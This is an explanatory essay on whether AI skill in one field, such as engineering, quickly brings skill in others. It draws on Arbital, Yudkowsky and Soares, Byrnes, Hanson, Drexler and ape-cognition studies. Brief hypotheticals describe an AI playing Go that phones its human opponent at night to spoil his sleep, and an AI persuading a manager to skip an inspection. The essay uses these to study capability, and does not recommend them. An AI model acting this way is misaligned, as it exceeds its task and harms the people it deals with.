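# Whether an AI strong in one ability can quickly gain others, and why safety researchers disagree

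## What is being asked when we ask whether one ability brings others?

AI systems tend to be uneven. A system may repair software better than most professionals and still design a poor biology experiment. AI safety researchers disagree about how long such unevenness lasts. Some expect a system that becomes very good in one field to become good in many others soon afterwards, perhaps before anyone has checked for the new abilities. Others expect each new ability to need its own data, practice and months of work. This matters for safety because developers choose their precautions partly by what a system can do, and an unexpected ability can make those precautions out of date.

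An AI might be an excellent engineer, able to design turbine blades and work out why a bridge joint failed, even though its developers never set out to teach it about people. How far is it from understanding human psychology well enough, say, to predict which argument would persuade a tired manager to skip an inspection? Perhaps a good part of the mental work is the same, even though the subjects seem to have little in common. An engineer who runs a large project also has to plan over months, revise a plan when a guess turns out wrong, and work out what a client meant by a vague brief.

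An ability, or capability, is what a system can do at a stated level in a stated field, whether or not it tends to do it. An engineering AI that could manipulate its client but never does still has the ability. The level matters because passing an undergraduate psychology exam takes much less skill than deceiving a wary stranger. A field, or domain, is a group of tasks that people treat as one subject, though these groupings may not reflect what the work involves. Transfer is improvement in one field caused by learning in another, and far transfer is transfer between fields that look unlike each other, such as engineering and psychology. Targeted effort is developers' work on a particular ability, such as collecting data for it, building practice tasks or writing rewards.

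### Blue cars, red cars and noughts and crosses

The question, in roughly this form, comes from *General intelligence*, a page on Arbital, a website meant to succeed Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, and the forum LessWrong later took over its pages. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates Arbital's best writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) to about 2015 to 2017, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, probably wrote *General intelligence*. Several of its passages appear in nearly the same words in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a companion page that he edited, last updated in February 2017. The question therefore predates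 today's chatbots, and the AI systems its author could observe were programs like AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go.

The Arbital page describes general intelligence as a capacity to learn a very wide range of fields without being built for each, which humans have much more of than chimpanzees. A system could be general and still weaker than a person at most things. The practical question is how much this capacity shortens the distance between one ability and another. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. The page's test is to take a natural design for an agent that can do X and ask how close it is to one for an agent that can do Y. A natural design is the sort developers would arrive at if they simply wanted X. The test specifies this because a determined programmer can always contrive a system that does X and is blocked from everything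 else.

At one end of the scale, two abilities can hardly be separated. Someone proposes to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. The Arbital reply compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Steering, braking and reading the road are the same whatever the car's color. A developer who wanted a blue-only driver would have to add a mechanism to stop it from driving red cars, and if that mechanism failed, the AI would be able to drive them.

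*General intelligence* argues that a system fit to drive any blue car it might meet could also handle red cars, because it must already cope with a range of situations that nobody could list in advance. The paper acknowledges an imagined objection that the two tasks are not strictly identical, since red cars go to different places along different roads. The argument depends on how varied the original task was. A program that only had to steer one blue car around one test track would be much less prepared to drive red ones.

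A short list of rules can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so it is the opposite error to insist that a program for the game needs some deep algorithm able to do everything a human can. Go is vastly harder, but it did not need general intelligence either, although some serious people had predicted that it would. Sometimes a specialised method works without bringing any other abilities.

An extreme case shows that general intelligence has limits. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. Suppose a programmer picks a long random text, computes its hash, and writes a tiny program that only prints the original text. That program "solves" the problem of recovering the text from its hash, which would defeat any general reasoner small enough to fit in the physical universe,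 however skilled it was in other fields. But a system that cannot solve this problem may still be able to learn to solve many others, so the example does not show that breadth of learning is an illusion or that a jump in breadth could not happen.

The disputes that matter are about cases between these. *General intelligence* lists several positions that people have seriously held. One is that a system built only to make predictions would not be easy to convert into an agent. Another is that a system that writes plans for people to carry out is not close to being a dangerous agent, and a related one makes the same claim about assistants that work only with a human in the loop. The list also includes the engineer example, in which an AI could, at a given moment, be superhumanly good at engineering but not very good at modelling people.

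That last position is quite modest because it only concerns what an AI can do "at a given moment." A person can accept that today's AI engineer knows little psychology and still expect it to learn the subject in an afternoon. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues for a much stronger view, that nobody can remove a general AI's ability to deceive and plot while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology. He uses the same comparison with cars, likening the difference between an AI that engineers and one that schemes to a difference in paint.

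### What the distance depends on

Where someone places a pair of abilities on this scale depends mostly on two beliefs, and holding one doesn't commit them to the other. The first is about how far the tasks break down into shared subproblems, meaning pieces of mental work, such as planning or error correction, that turn up in both. The second is about whether a general method solves the task well compared with a specialised one. Chess and engineering both involve planning, but a method of planning that works in chess may not work in engineering. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, planned chess moves very well but could not even play draughts, because its builders had found a way to win at chess that was useful for very little else.

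The distance from X to Y therefore depends on how a system does X, and a score in X may not show that. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well drive those routes faster. But if they both have to go somewhere new, Alice gets lost, while Beth can find her way, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even help to lay out the streets of another town. A test of only the practised routes would rate Alice higher and would not show how much closer Beth is to these other abilities.

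François Chollet, an AI researcher, similarly defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. On this definition, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough data can train a system to do well at a known task. A fair measure has to account for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it had, and how different the new task was from the old ones. For the engineer, this suggests a rough way to measure the distance between engineering and psychology, by comparing how much less data, practice and computing power a system already good at engineering needs to learn psychology than a similar system that is not.

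It also matters whether a finished system generalises or the method for making it does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess, and that the same algorithm did well at Atari video games. That makes the algorithm more general than Deep Blue, but the developers trained a new player for each game, and the Go player could not play chess. A general method lets developers produce many specialists with little extra effort, but it does not give one specialist the abilities of another.

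### Four ways to come by an ability

When people report that an AI has acquired a new ability, they may be describing any of four quite different events.

The system may have had the ability all along, unnoticed. Suppose nobody had asked the engineering system about human psychology until a tester did, and it gave answers a clinical psychologist would endorse. The system hasn't changed, but anyone who relied on the old list of its abilities would be about as surprised as if it had learned the subject overnight.

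The ability may instead grow as a by-product of broad training, or of training aimed at something else. For example, developers might train the engineer on another large batch of design problems, many with unclear briefs, and its guesses about what clients want might improve along with its designs. Tests before and after the training would reveal the change only if they covered psychology.

A system may also gain other abilities on its own while in use. AlphaGo could plan only over legal moves on the board. *General intelligence* describes an imagined general AI that also aims to win at Go. It works out that its opponent is human, that people play worse when short of sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It then calls the opponent in the middle of the night. Each step requires knowledge unrelated to Go, which the system acquires in pursuit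 of its goal. A test before release could miss these abilities entirely, since the system would gain them later.

Finally, developers may train the ability in on purpose. They collect counselling transcripts, write practice conversations and reward the good ones, and after six months the engineering AI understands people rather well. This shows what a team can build when it tries. Unlike an unnoticed ability, a by-product or a self-taught skill, it doesn't help us tell whether skill in engineering brings skill in psychology.

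### How developers train current models

Knowing how current systems are made helps in telling these events apart in practice. Most of the leading ones are large language models. Each has at its core a network containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, which takes in text and predicts what comes next.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous body of text and other data through the network. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's numbers to make the right fragment a little more likely. This happens trillions of times. Nobody needs to label passages as engineering or psychology. The model predicts the next line of a bridge inspection report better if it gets the load calculation right, and the next line of a novel better if it keeps track of what a jealous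 husband believes, so the same procedure pushes it towards both abilities.

In supervised fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining, the model learns to imitate examples, typically a request paired with a good response. This turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers use far fewer examples than there are documents in pretraining, and they choose them much more deliberately.

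In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. No one has to demonstrate the right method, so the model can find methods that none of its examples contained. The attempts are usually scored in a training environment, a set of practice tasks with automatic marking. For programming, an environment might hold a copy of a real software project with a fault in it, tools for editing and running the code, and tests that pass only once the fault is gone. Psychology is harder to score because there is no equivalent test for whether a model has understood a grieving colleague. Developers can use human ratings or another model's judgement instead, but both are easier to fool.

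### When is an ability untargeted?

The phrase "without targeted effort" was easy to apply to older systems. The novelist Robin Sloan observed, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, that landmark programs from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold each had a particular purpose, while training language models turned out to have much wider effects. Sloan's observation is commentary without measurements, but the contrast is useful. AlphaGo's training contained nothing about telephones, so if it had started making calls, nobody would have suspected that it had learned about them from its training data.

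Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject. If a model developed for engineering turns out to be good at psychology, its developers may truthfully say they never aimed for that, yet its pretraining may have included more case histories, advice columns and novels than any psychologist could read in a lifetime. Because the model was trained on psychology even though nobody targeted it, its skill there is poor evidence that engineering had anything to do with it. Someone who believes abilities are separate skills can explain the result by saying that the model learned both subjects because both were in the data.

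Developers can also target an ability to different degrees. They filter their pretraining text and decide how heavily to weight each kind. Doubling the share of medical papers targets medicine, though with far less effort than writing ten thousand diagnostic exercises. Companies seldom publish these choices in full, so when a model improves sharply in some field, outsiders often cannot tell whether developers worked on that field or the gain came from training aimed at other things.

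A cleaner comparison starts from two copies of one pretrained model. A researcher gives only one copy a long course of engineering practice, then tests both on psychology. Both copies had the same pretraining, so it cannot explain a difference between them. If the practised copy does better, the practice is the likely cause, but the engineering tasks may already have included some psychology. For example, working from a confused client's brief involves quite a lot of it.

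## Why do some researchers expect abilities to arrive together?

The main argument starts from a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same parts as a human one and is about a third of the size. Yet humans build dams, prove theorems and land probes on Mars, and chimpanzees do nothing of the kind. The version of the argument on Arbital moves from this contrast to a conclusion about machines:

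1. Humans do much better than chimpanzees in a huge range of fields that appear unrelated.
2. Natural selection did not prepare humans for most of those fields one by one, since no prehistoric ancestor left more children by being good at calculus.
3. The fields must therefore share subproblems, and human brains must have become better at solving them.
4. A machine that gets good at the shared subproblems will therefore be close to many abilities at once, including some its developers never considered.

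Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point about natural selection by comparing humans with two animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but either would die attempting the other's dive. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Our genes contain no instructions for building a submarine, so that ability must come from our capacity to learn.

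Older trades make the idea of shared subproblems easier to see. Someone in ancient Greece who knew nothing about the brain might watch a ship's captain, a smith and a spearman and reasonably conclude that their skills were separate talents. Ships and anvils look nothing alike, and a good spearman still has to train before he can fight with a sword and shield.

A captain, a smith and a spearman all need to correct their movements while making them, and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, helps with this. They also build long actions out of shorter ones. A smith makes a blade by heating, hammering and cooling the metal, for example, and each of those steps contains smaller ones. One hypothesis is that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does much of this combining. If humans have larger or better versions of these two structures than chimpanzees do, they could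 be better at all three trades without having evolved for any of them. The Arbital article calls this example hugely oversimplified. Nobody has a real list of the shared subproblems, which would be much longer.

This argument is about how humans differ from chimpanzees, so it depends very little on the general factor in human test scores, which describes how people differ from each other.

### What can apes and toddlers do?

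Comparisons of human and ape intelligence usually set educated adults, who have books and teachers, against apes, who have neither. Herrmann, Call and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds.

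They did not. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each group and for a few individual tasks, which show how much scores vary around the averages.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
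| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and that their results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. But they noted that the children also beat the apes on three physical tasks that required judging a cause before acting, including the one with the noise. So the human speciality might be understanding causes that nobody can see, such as other people's thoughts. That would be the kind of shared subproblem the Arbital argument depends on, because a mechanic looking for a hidden fault and a manager guessing at a hidden motive would both rely on it.

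De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) doubted that the tests were fair, because the apes had to deal with human testers. They noted that apes do learn socially from a familiar ape or from a human they have bonded with. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this worry. They found that an ape's boldness with new people and objects did not predict its social scores, and that earlier studies using the same tasks gave no sign that human testers mattered. Even if the objection is right, it only shrinks the gap in social skill. There would still be no gap in physical skill, so the objection does little to show that toddlers are better all round.

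A more useful objection is that the tests may be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. A set of tests that barely separates monkeys from apes could also miss a real difference between apes and children. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* used tasks based on what apes do in the wild, and found that children could reinvent at least 11 of 12 tool-using behaviours without a demonstration. The toddlers' poor score with the stick therefore probably understates what they can do with tools. Still, the paper concluded only that young children's physical reasoning is at least level with that of apes, which falls far short of showing a gap as large as the one between a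 chimpanzee and an engineer.

The better reply is that a test at age two and a half comes too early. General intelligence, as the Arbital page uses the term, is a capacity to learn, and toddlers have had little time to use it. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children with 26 chimpanzees and 23 bonobos, all between about two and four years old. The children and apes did equally well on physical tasks at two, but by four the children were ahead, while the apes were still performing as they had at two. The children already led on social tasks at two, and their lead grew. Data from 44 young apes tracked over three years supported the same pattern.

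We'd expect this if humans were better learners across the board, but also if they were mainly better at learning from other humans. A four-year-old has had two more years than a two-year-old of adults naming things, counting aloud and correcting mistakes. Wobber and colleagues tested the second explanation, that early social skills speed up the rest of a child's development. Their results fit it well, but they can't show whether the children learned more from the physical world directly or made better use of their teachers.

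### How much of the difference is culture?

Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thinks culture explains most of what humans can do. One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose ships became trapped in Arctic ice off King William Island. Franklin died there with 128 officers and crew, according to a profile of Henrich by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Inuit families who had long lived in the region, but they had not inherited the knowledge of how to hunt, dress and travel there. They could not work it out in time.

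Henrich and Muthukrishna extend this to cleverness in general in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023). They argue that natural selection enlarged the human brain mostly so that people could learn from others and pass knowledge on, and that people solve problems well largely because they inherit tools for thinking, such as counting systems and fractions. They also point out that several people have often invented the same thing at about the same time, as with calculus and the telephone, which suggests that the ingredients were already circulating and no single brain was essential. In American records from 1880 to 1940, people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in counties with a greater variety of backgrounds. Living in a particular county doesn't change a person's innate brainpower, so the people around them probably made some of the difference.

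If Henrich is right, the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. Humans had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone proved a theorem. Our species may be able to both prove theorems and land probes on Mars because both depend on the same libraries, schools and trade routes. Physics and medicine would then have advanced through separate stocks of knowledge, each built over generations. Someone who thinks of machines in the same way will expect an AI to need a similar stock of knowledge for every field and to gain its abilities one at a time.

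But culture can't be the whole explanation. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with humans and had not picked up human skills. A human child can learn whatever its community knows, such as sailing, smithing or algebra, so something about the child's brain must make this possible. The cultural objection implies that humans are good at learning what others have worked out, rather than at working things out alone, but that ability is still very general.

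The difference between these two views matters most in fields that nobody has written about. A machine that learned from culture as well as people do could pick up organic chemistry quickly, because there are textbooks. With a newly discovered disease, it would have to wait for experiments, as people do. A machine that was better at reasoning from a few observations would have an advantage there too. Language models make the comparison with human prehistory harder, because developers train them on an enormous share of written culture from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of their online supplement, accept that language may have set our ancestors apart, but add that it may not have the same effect on AI, since AI systems had some language and science from the beginning.

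### Would a machine have to work the same way?

If human brains use the same machinery for sailing, smithing and mathematics, the reason might lie in the tasks, or it might lie only in humans. Our line separated from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago, which left very little time to evolve specialized machinery for physics. Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, suggests that we reason about abstract subjects through metaphor, using faculties that evolved for handling objects and dealing with other people. On this account, the fields share machinery because humans had no other machinery to use.

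AI developers can build a separate system for each task, and sometimes the specialised system is much better than a general one. Deep Blue was one example. Another was AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that became superhuman by playing only against itself. The general way humans solve problems may work rather badly. Human programmers, for example, write software with brains that evolved to throw stones and avoid predators, which may be one reason software has so many bugs.

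The case for specialists is strongest when a task has clear boundaries, as a board game does. It is weaker for a task like running a factory, where a late delivery might be caused by a software fault, a storm or a resentful supplier. A developer could build a specialist for each possibility, but someone would still have to decide which ones were needed and combine their answers. A system that can learn about many fields may cost less to build for this kind of work. If so, the fourth step of the argument is somewhat persuasive even if a machine solves the problems in its own way.

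The abilities that arrive together in a machine may also differ from those that go together in people. A language model learns from text, so writing a contract and writing a sonnet could be closely related abilities for it, while opening a stiff door, which any healthy adult can do, could be only distantly related to both. The human example therefore gives a reason to expect abilities to arrive together, but it is a poor guide to which ones will. This makes surprises more likely, because people naturally judge an AI's other abilities by what a person with the same skill could do.

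An AI that was excellent at planning, error correction and everything else on the list would still have to learn the facts of a new field, just as a smith with all of a ship captain's general skills would still have to learn the tides. The argument gives a reason to expect that the AI would need less data and practice than a beginner, but we can't use it to estimate whether the remaining work would take an afternoon or a year.

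### Do people underestimate what tasks have in common?

The observer in ancient Greece was mistaken because the differences between a ship and an anvil were visible, while the mental work common to making both was not. The Arbital author argues that we are in much the same position. We still don't know how the brain learns such a wide variety of fields, so there must be common subproblems that we haven't discovered. We also tend to compare people with other people, so we notice that one friend is good at music and another at mathematics, and forget how much better both are than a chimpanzee.

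The next step in the argument is a rule from probability theory. Your present belief should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after learning more, each weighted by how likely you think you are to end up with it. So if you expect that learning more will, on average, move your belief in a certain direction, you should move it that way now.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that engineering and psychology share most of their mental work. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that a good theory of the brain would raise her estimate to 60%, and a 20% chance that it would lower it to 30%. Her expected future estimate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. This is inconsistent with her current 40%, so she should either raise it to 54% or change her mind about what the theory is likely to show.

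The rule is correct, but it does not explain where her 80% comes from. The example of the ship's captain suggests that discoveries tend to reveal hidden similarities, but it was chosen to illustrate that, and other discoveries have revealed hidden differences. Neurologists have found patients who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage but can still read, which suggests that these abilities are more separate than they seem. A reader commenting on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a similar point about AI. The reader lists logic, planning, strategic games, language and art as abilities that people once thought required some core of generality, and argues that engineers managed to break each one into parts like any other technology. Someone guided by these examples would expect to move towards the view that skills are separate, and by the same rule they should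 do so now.

Henrich and Muthukrishna describe another bias that could lead people to overrate general intelligence. They think researchers in Western countries are especially inclined to explain achievements by the qualities of individuals, and they call the resulting picture "the myth of the heroic brain." Someone with this bias credits a rocket to a powerful mind and overlooks the thousands of people whose earlier work its designers relied on. The same person could also underestimate how much sailing has in common with smithing, but the two biases push expectations of AI in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger. The Arbital author admits that arguments about people's psychology can't supply facts about the world. It seems reasonable to be less certain that two unlike fields have little in common, but these arguments don't justify a large shift towards thinking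 they have a lot in common.

### A simple core of intelligence

Some researchers make a bolder claim than the original argument, which allowed for many shared subproblems and many separate improvements to the brain. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is the human cortex, which contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak, move and do science. The instructions for building it have to fit into the human genome, which is rather small. And people with the same, unmodified brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rocket ships.

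Byrnes compares three expectations about how an AI will come to do industrial design. Many economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit the AI to the job. Researchers who expect language models to become generally intelligent think that other AIs will eventually do this work. Byrnes thinks that nobody will need to do it, because the AI will learn the job as a person would. A person operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves within a few hours, without anyone having to breed a new kind of human for the task.

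Byrnes expects such an AI to learn new subjects quickly rather than know everything from the start. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked, then spend a day reading and trying out the code, and come back understanding it better than any human expert. A list of its abilities would therefore quickly go out of date. Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, people would need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to make it far better than humans at nearly everything.

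Much of this depends on the cortex being as uniform as Byrnes thinks. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that favours a similar view, describes the main alternative, that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and only a few of them do any general learning. If that is closer to the truth, there may be no simple core to find. A reader's comment on Byrnes's post raises a different objection, quoting the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex." On that view, developers already have much of the core, but they have still needed huge amounts of data and computing power to get good results from it.

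Byrnes rejects this because he thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. He thinks they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what humans already know. That part of his case looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI systems have since helped solve mathematics problems that no human had solved. A simpler and more efficient algorithm could still exist, but the limits of current systems are now weaker evidence for one.

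### Is there a threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't commit themselves to a simple core, believe that generality comes in degrees but that a small increase can sometimes have a very large effect. They compare this to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron released in a lump of uranium leads on average to slightly less than one more, the reaction dies out. With a little more uranium, the average rises to slightly above one and the reaction grows out of control, although each atom splits in the same way as before. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually, and humans have no special engineering module that chimpanzees lack. Yet the difference in what the two species can do is enormous, which suggests to Yudkowsky and Soares that the human line crossed some threshold.

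Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know what threshold human brains crossed. It could have been communication, a grasp of abstract ideas, or several abilities that all had to become good enough before any of them was much use. This makes it very hard to say how close an AI is. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, by an unofficial estimate of the size of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. That is roughly five fourfold increases. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI has crossed the threshold yet, so size alone is evidently not what matters, at least for language models.

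Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete machine can, with enough time and memory, carry out any computation that any computer can, while a machine that falls just short has limits that extra speed won't remove. Ruthenis thinks human minds are universal in a similar sense, because we can form a concept of anything and then use it to make plans. He therefore expects skill at engineering and skill at deception to arrive together. He allows that a system with general intelligence might be weak at first, while the general part of it has little influence over what it does.

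This is hard to test from outside. If you tell a language model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and ask it to add 3, it will answer 2. It may have learned something new, or it may have put the word into a slot in a method it already had. In 2023 Ruthenis believed that language models only ever reused methods in this way, and he took their lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence for this. AI's recent results in mathematics have weakened that evidence. On his account, either models have crossed the threshold, or they can do original mathematics below it with a large enough stock of learned methods. If the latter is true, people can get a great deal of useful work from AI without general intelligence, which he had thought impossible.

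The first reader to comment on Ruthenis's post questioned the comparison with Turing-completeness, because even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. A computer with a single instruction can be, and so can Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells that changes according to eight simple rules. If general intelligence has a threshold like that, the reader suggested, the neural networks of 1995 may already have been past it. Ruthenis replied that without a meaningful threshold he would expect animals' minds to be more varied, humans to be worse at unfamiliar problems and the world to make less sense to us. But the world made very little sense to people for most of history, and they came to understand it slowly, by pooling what they learned. And although Rule 110 can in principle run any program, someone still has to write the program, so we could know that a system had passed such a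 low threshold and still know almost nothing about how soon it would be good at anything in particular.

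## Why do others expect abilities to arrive one at a time?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects machines to eventually outperform people at nearly all mental work, but doubts that any single discovery will get them there. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks on a blog they shared, and their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon surpasses everyone else.

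They were mainly arguing about whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world, which is a different question from whether skill in engineering brings skill in psychology. But Hanson's main reason for doubting that a small project could outgrow the world is also a reason to expect abilities to arrive separately.

### Content and architecture

Hanson divides an AI system into content and architecture. Content is the many small parts that a developer can add or replace without disturbing the others. For an engineering AI, it might include the strength of a certain steel, a routine for reading drawings and a rule about when suppliers tend to be late. Architecture is the few features that everything else depends on. Hanson thinks AI systems improve mostly by gaining content. If so, a developer who had collected the content for engineering would still have to collect most of the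 content for psychology.

Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered far more. In his view, a machine with the right architecture would need only a few programmers to teach it at first, and could then learn from whatever was online.

Hanson made fun of this view in 2010 with a story about cities. Land around New York is enormously valuable because of how people have organised themselves there, yet nobody deeply understands why the city works so well. In his story, some geniuses discover a deep theory of cities, design a perfect one and earn trillions when everybody moves in. Hanson wrote that nobody expects this to happen because a city works well when people get a lot of details right, and he thinks the same is true of minds.

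He also estimated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to overtake the world. He took the world to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, since it has nearly that many people. An AI at one person's level would then need about 33 doublings to match the world, and he assumed that it would start well below that level. But the calculation assumes that the abilities of separate minds add up. Yudkowsky had already disputed this, pointing out that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, even though together they have about as much brain.

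Hanson's evidence comes mostly from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he pointed out that the performance of the best locomotive in each year from about 1800 rose fairly smoothly, and even the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Academic citations are similar. A few papers get a great many, but most citations go to the rest, in mathematics as much as in other fields. Hanson thinks most of the value of tools also lies in the specific ones, and he expects the same of whatever makes a mind intelligent. He suspects that people who disagree picture someone like the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that five things about his mind must have been better, when it could have been 100,000.

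This evidence shows how progress has usually gone, but it can't rule out an exception. Hanson acknowledged that if intelligence has a few very large pieces that researchers haven't found yet, the record so far would look much the same.

Even if a mind relies on many different tools, it may not gain abilities one at a time. A reader of a later exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky compared the mind to a toolbox in which each tool does a small part of many jobs, and none is just for building wardrobes or chests of drawers. Suppose there are ten tools, and each combination of three is enough for a different job, making 120 possible jobs. Someone with five tools can do 10 of them. Someone with nine can do 84, and the tenth tool adds another 36. In this example, abilities arrive slowly at first and then quickly, even without a master tool.

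Hanson would probably reply that most of the mind's tools are much more specialised than a hammer. If a typical tool is useful for only one or two jobs, a new one never adds much. So even if he is right that intelligence has thousands of parts, we still need to know how many fields a typical part is useful in.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

The two men returned to the subject in 2017 because of AlphaGo Zero, which had become superhuman after three days of playing against itself and was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published that October, Yudkowsky explained why he considered this evidence for his side.

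People had spent centuries working out Go tactics and teaching them to children. AlphaGo Zero's developers discarded all of this, and the program got better. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be saying that accumulated knowledge of this kind would prevent an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. The developers also simplified the design by using one neural network instead of the earlier program's two. In only about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against such fast progress, even though he was arguing that progress could be fast.

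Hanson was much less impressed by AlphaGo Zero. He replied that computer science already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line through data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. But most real problems, he argued, need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. We can therefore learn very little about what a broadly capable system would need from one capable system that relies mainly on one tool. He thought the best evidence would come from broad systems themselves, and that the human brain, arguably one of them, looks complicated.

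Go is an unusually favourable case for Yudkowsky, because a program that knows the rules can generate unlimited practice, which isn't possible in medicine. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He suggested that Hanson might fall back on claiming that many facts about the real world are hard to learn however fast you think, and he asked people to watch for evidence against this.

One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models have since provided quite a lot of this data. After rereading Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented that much of it could also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models from 2019 and 2020. These models combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialised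 programs without extra training for the task.

Hanson's record is mixed. He predicted in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences "will come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources," which is a fair description of how developers make a language model. But he had in mind a different way of acquiring that content. In 2008 he spoke up for Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades writing down common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky called it hopeless. Language models acquired far more content than Cyc by running one general procedure over text that people had written for other reasons.

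In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long. He based this partly on asking experienced researchers how far their specialities had come in the past 20 years and projecting the same pace forward. That works well if each speciality advances through its own discoveries, but the past pace of each is a poor guide if one method can improve many of them together. Hanson did say his projection depended on conditions staying roughly the same.

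### Can a system be able to learn anything and know nothing?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what developers would choose to build. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) begins with an ambiguity in the word "intelligent." It can describe a child who learns quickly but can't do much yet, or an expert who is already skilled, even if an injury has left him unable to form new memories.

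In people, learning and competence nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can train a system and then release a copy that no longer learns. Drexler points out that even a perfectly general learning algorithm would only make it possible to learn any given field. Somebody would still have to supply the data, time and computing power, and nobody has enough of these for every field.

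Drexler therefore thinks of AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, steering a car or designing an aircraft. He counts the ability to learn as one more service, that of building new services. On this view, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection and not to any one system in it.

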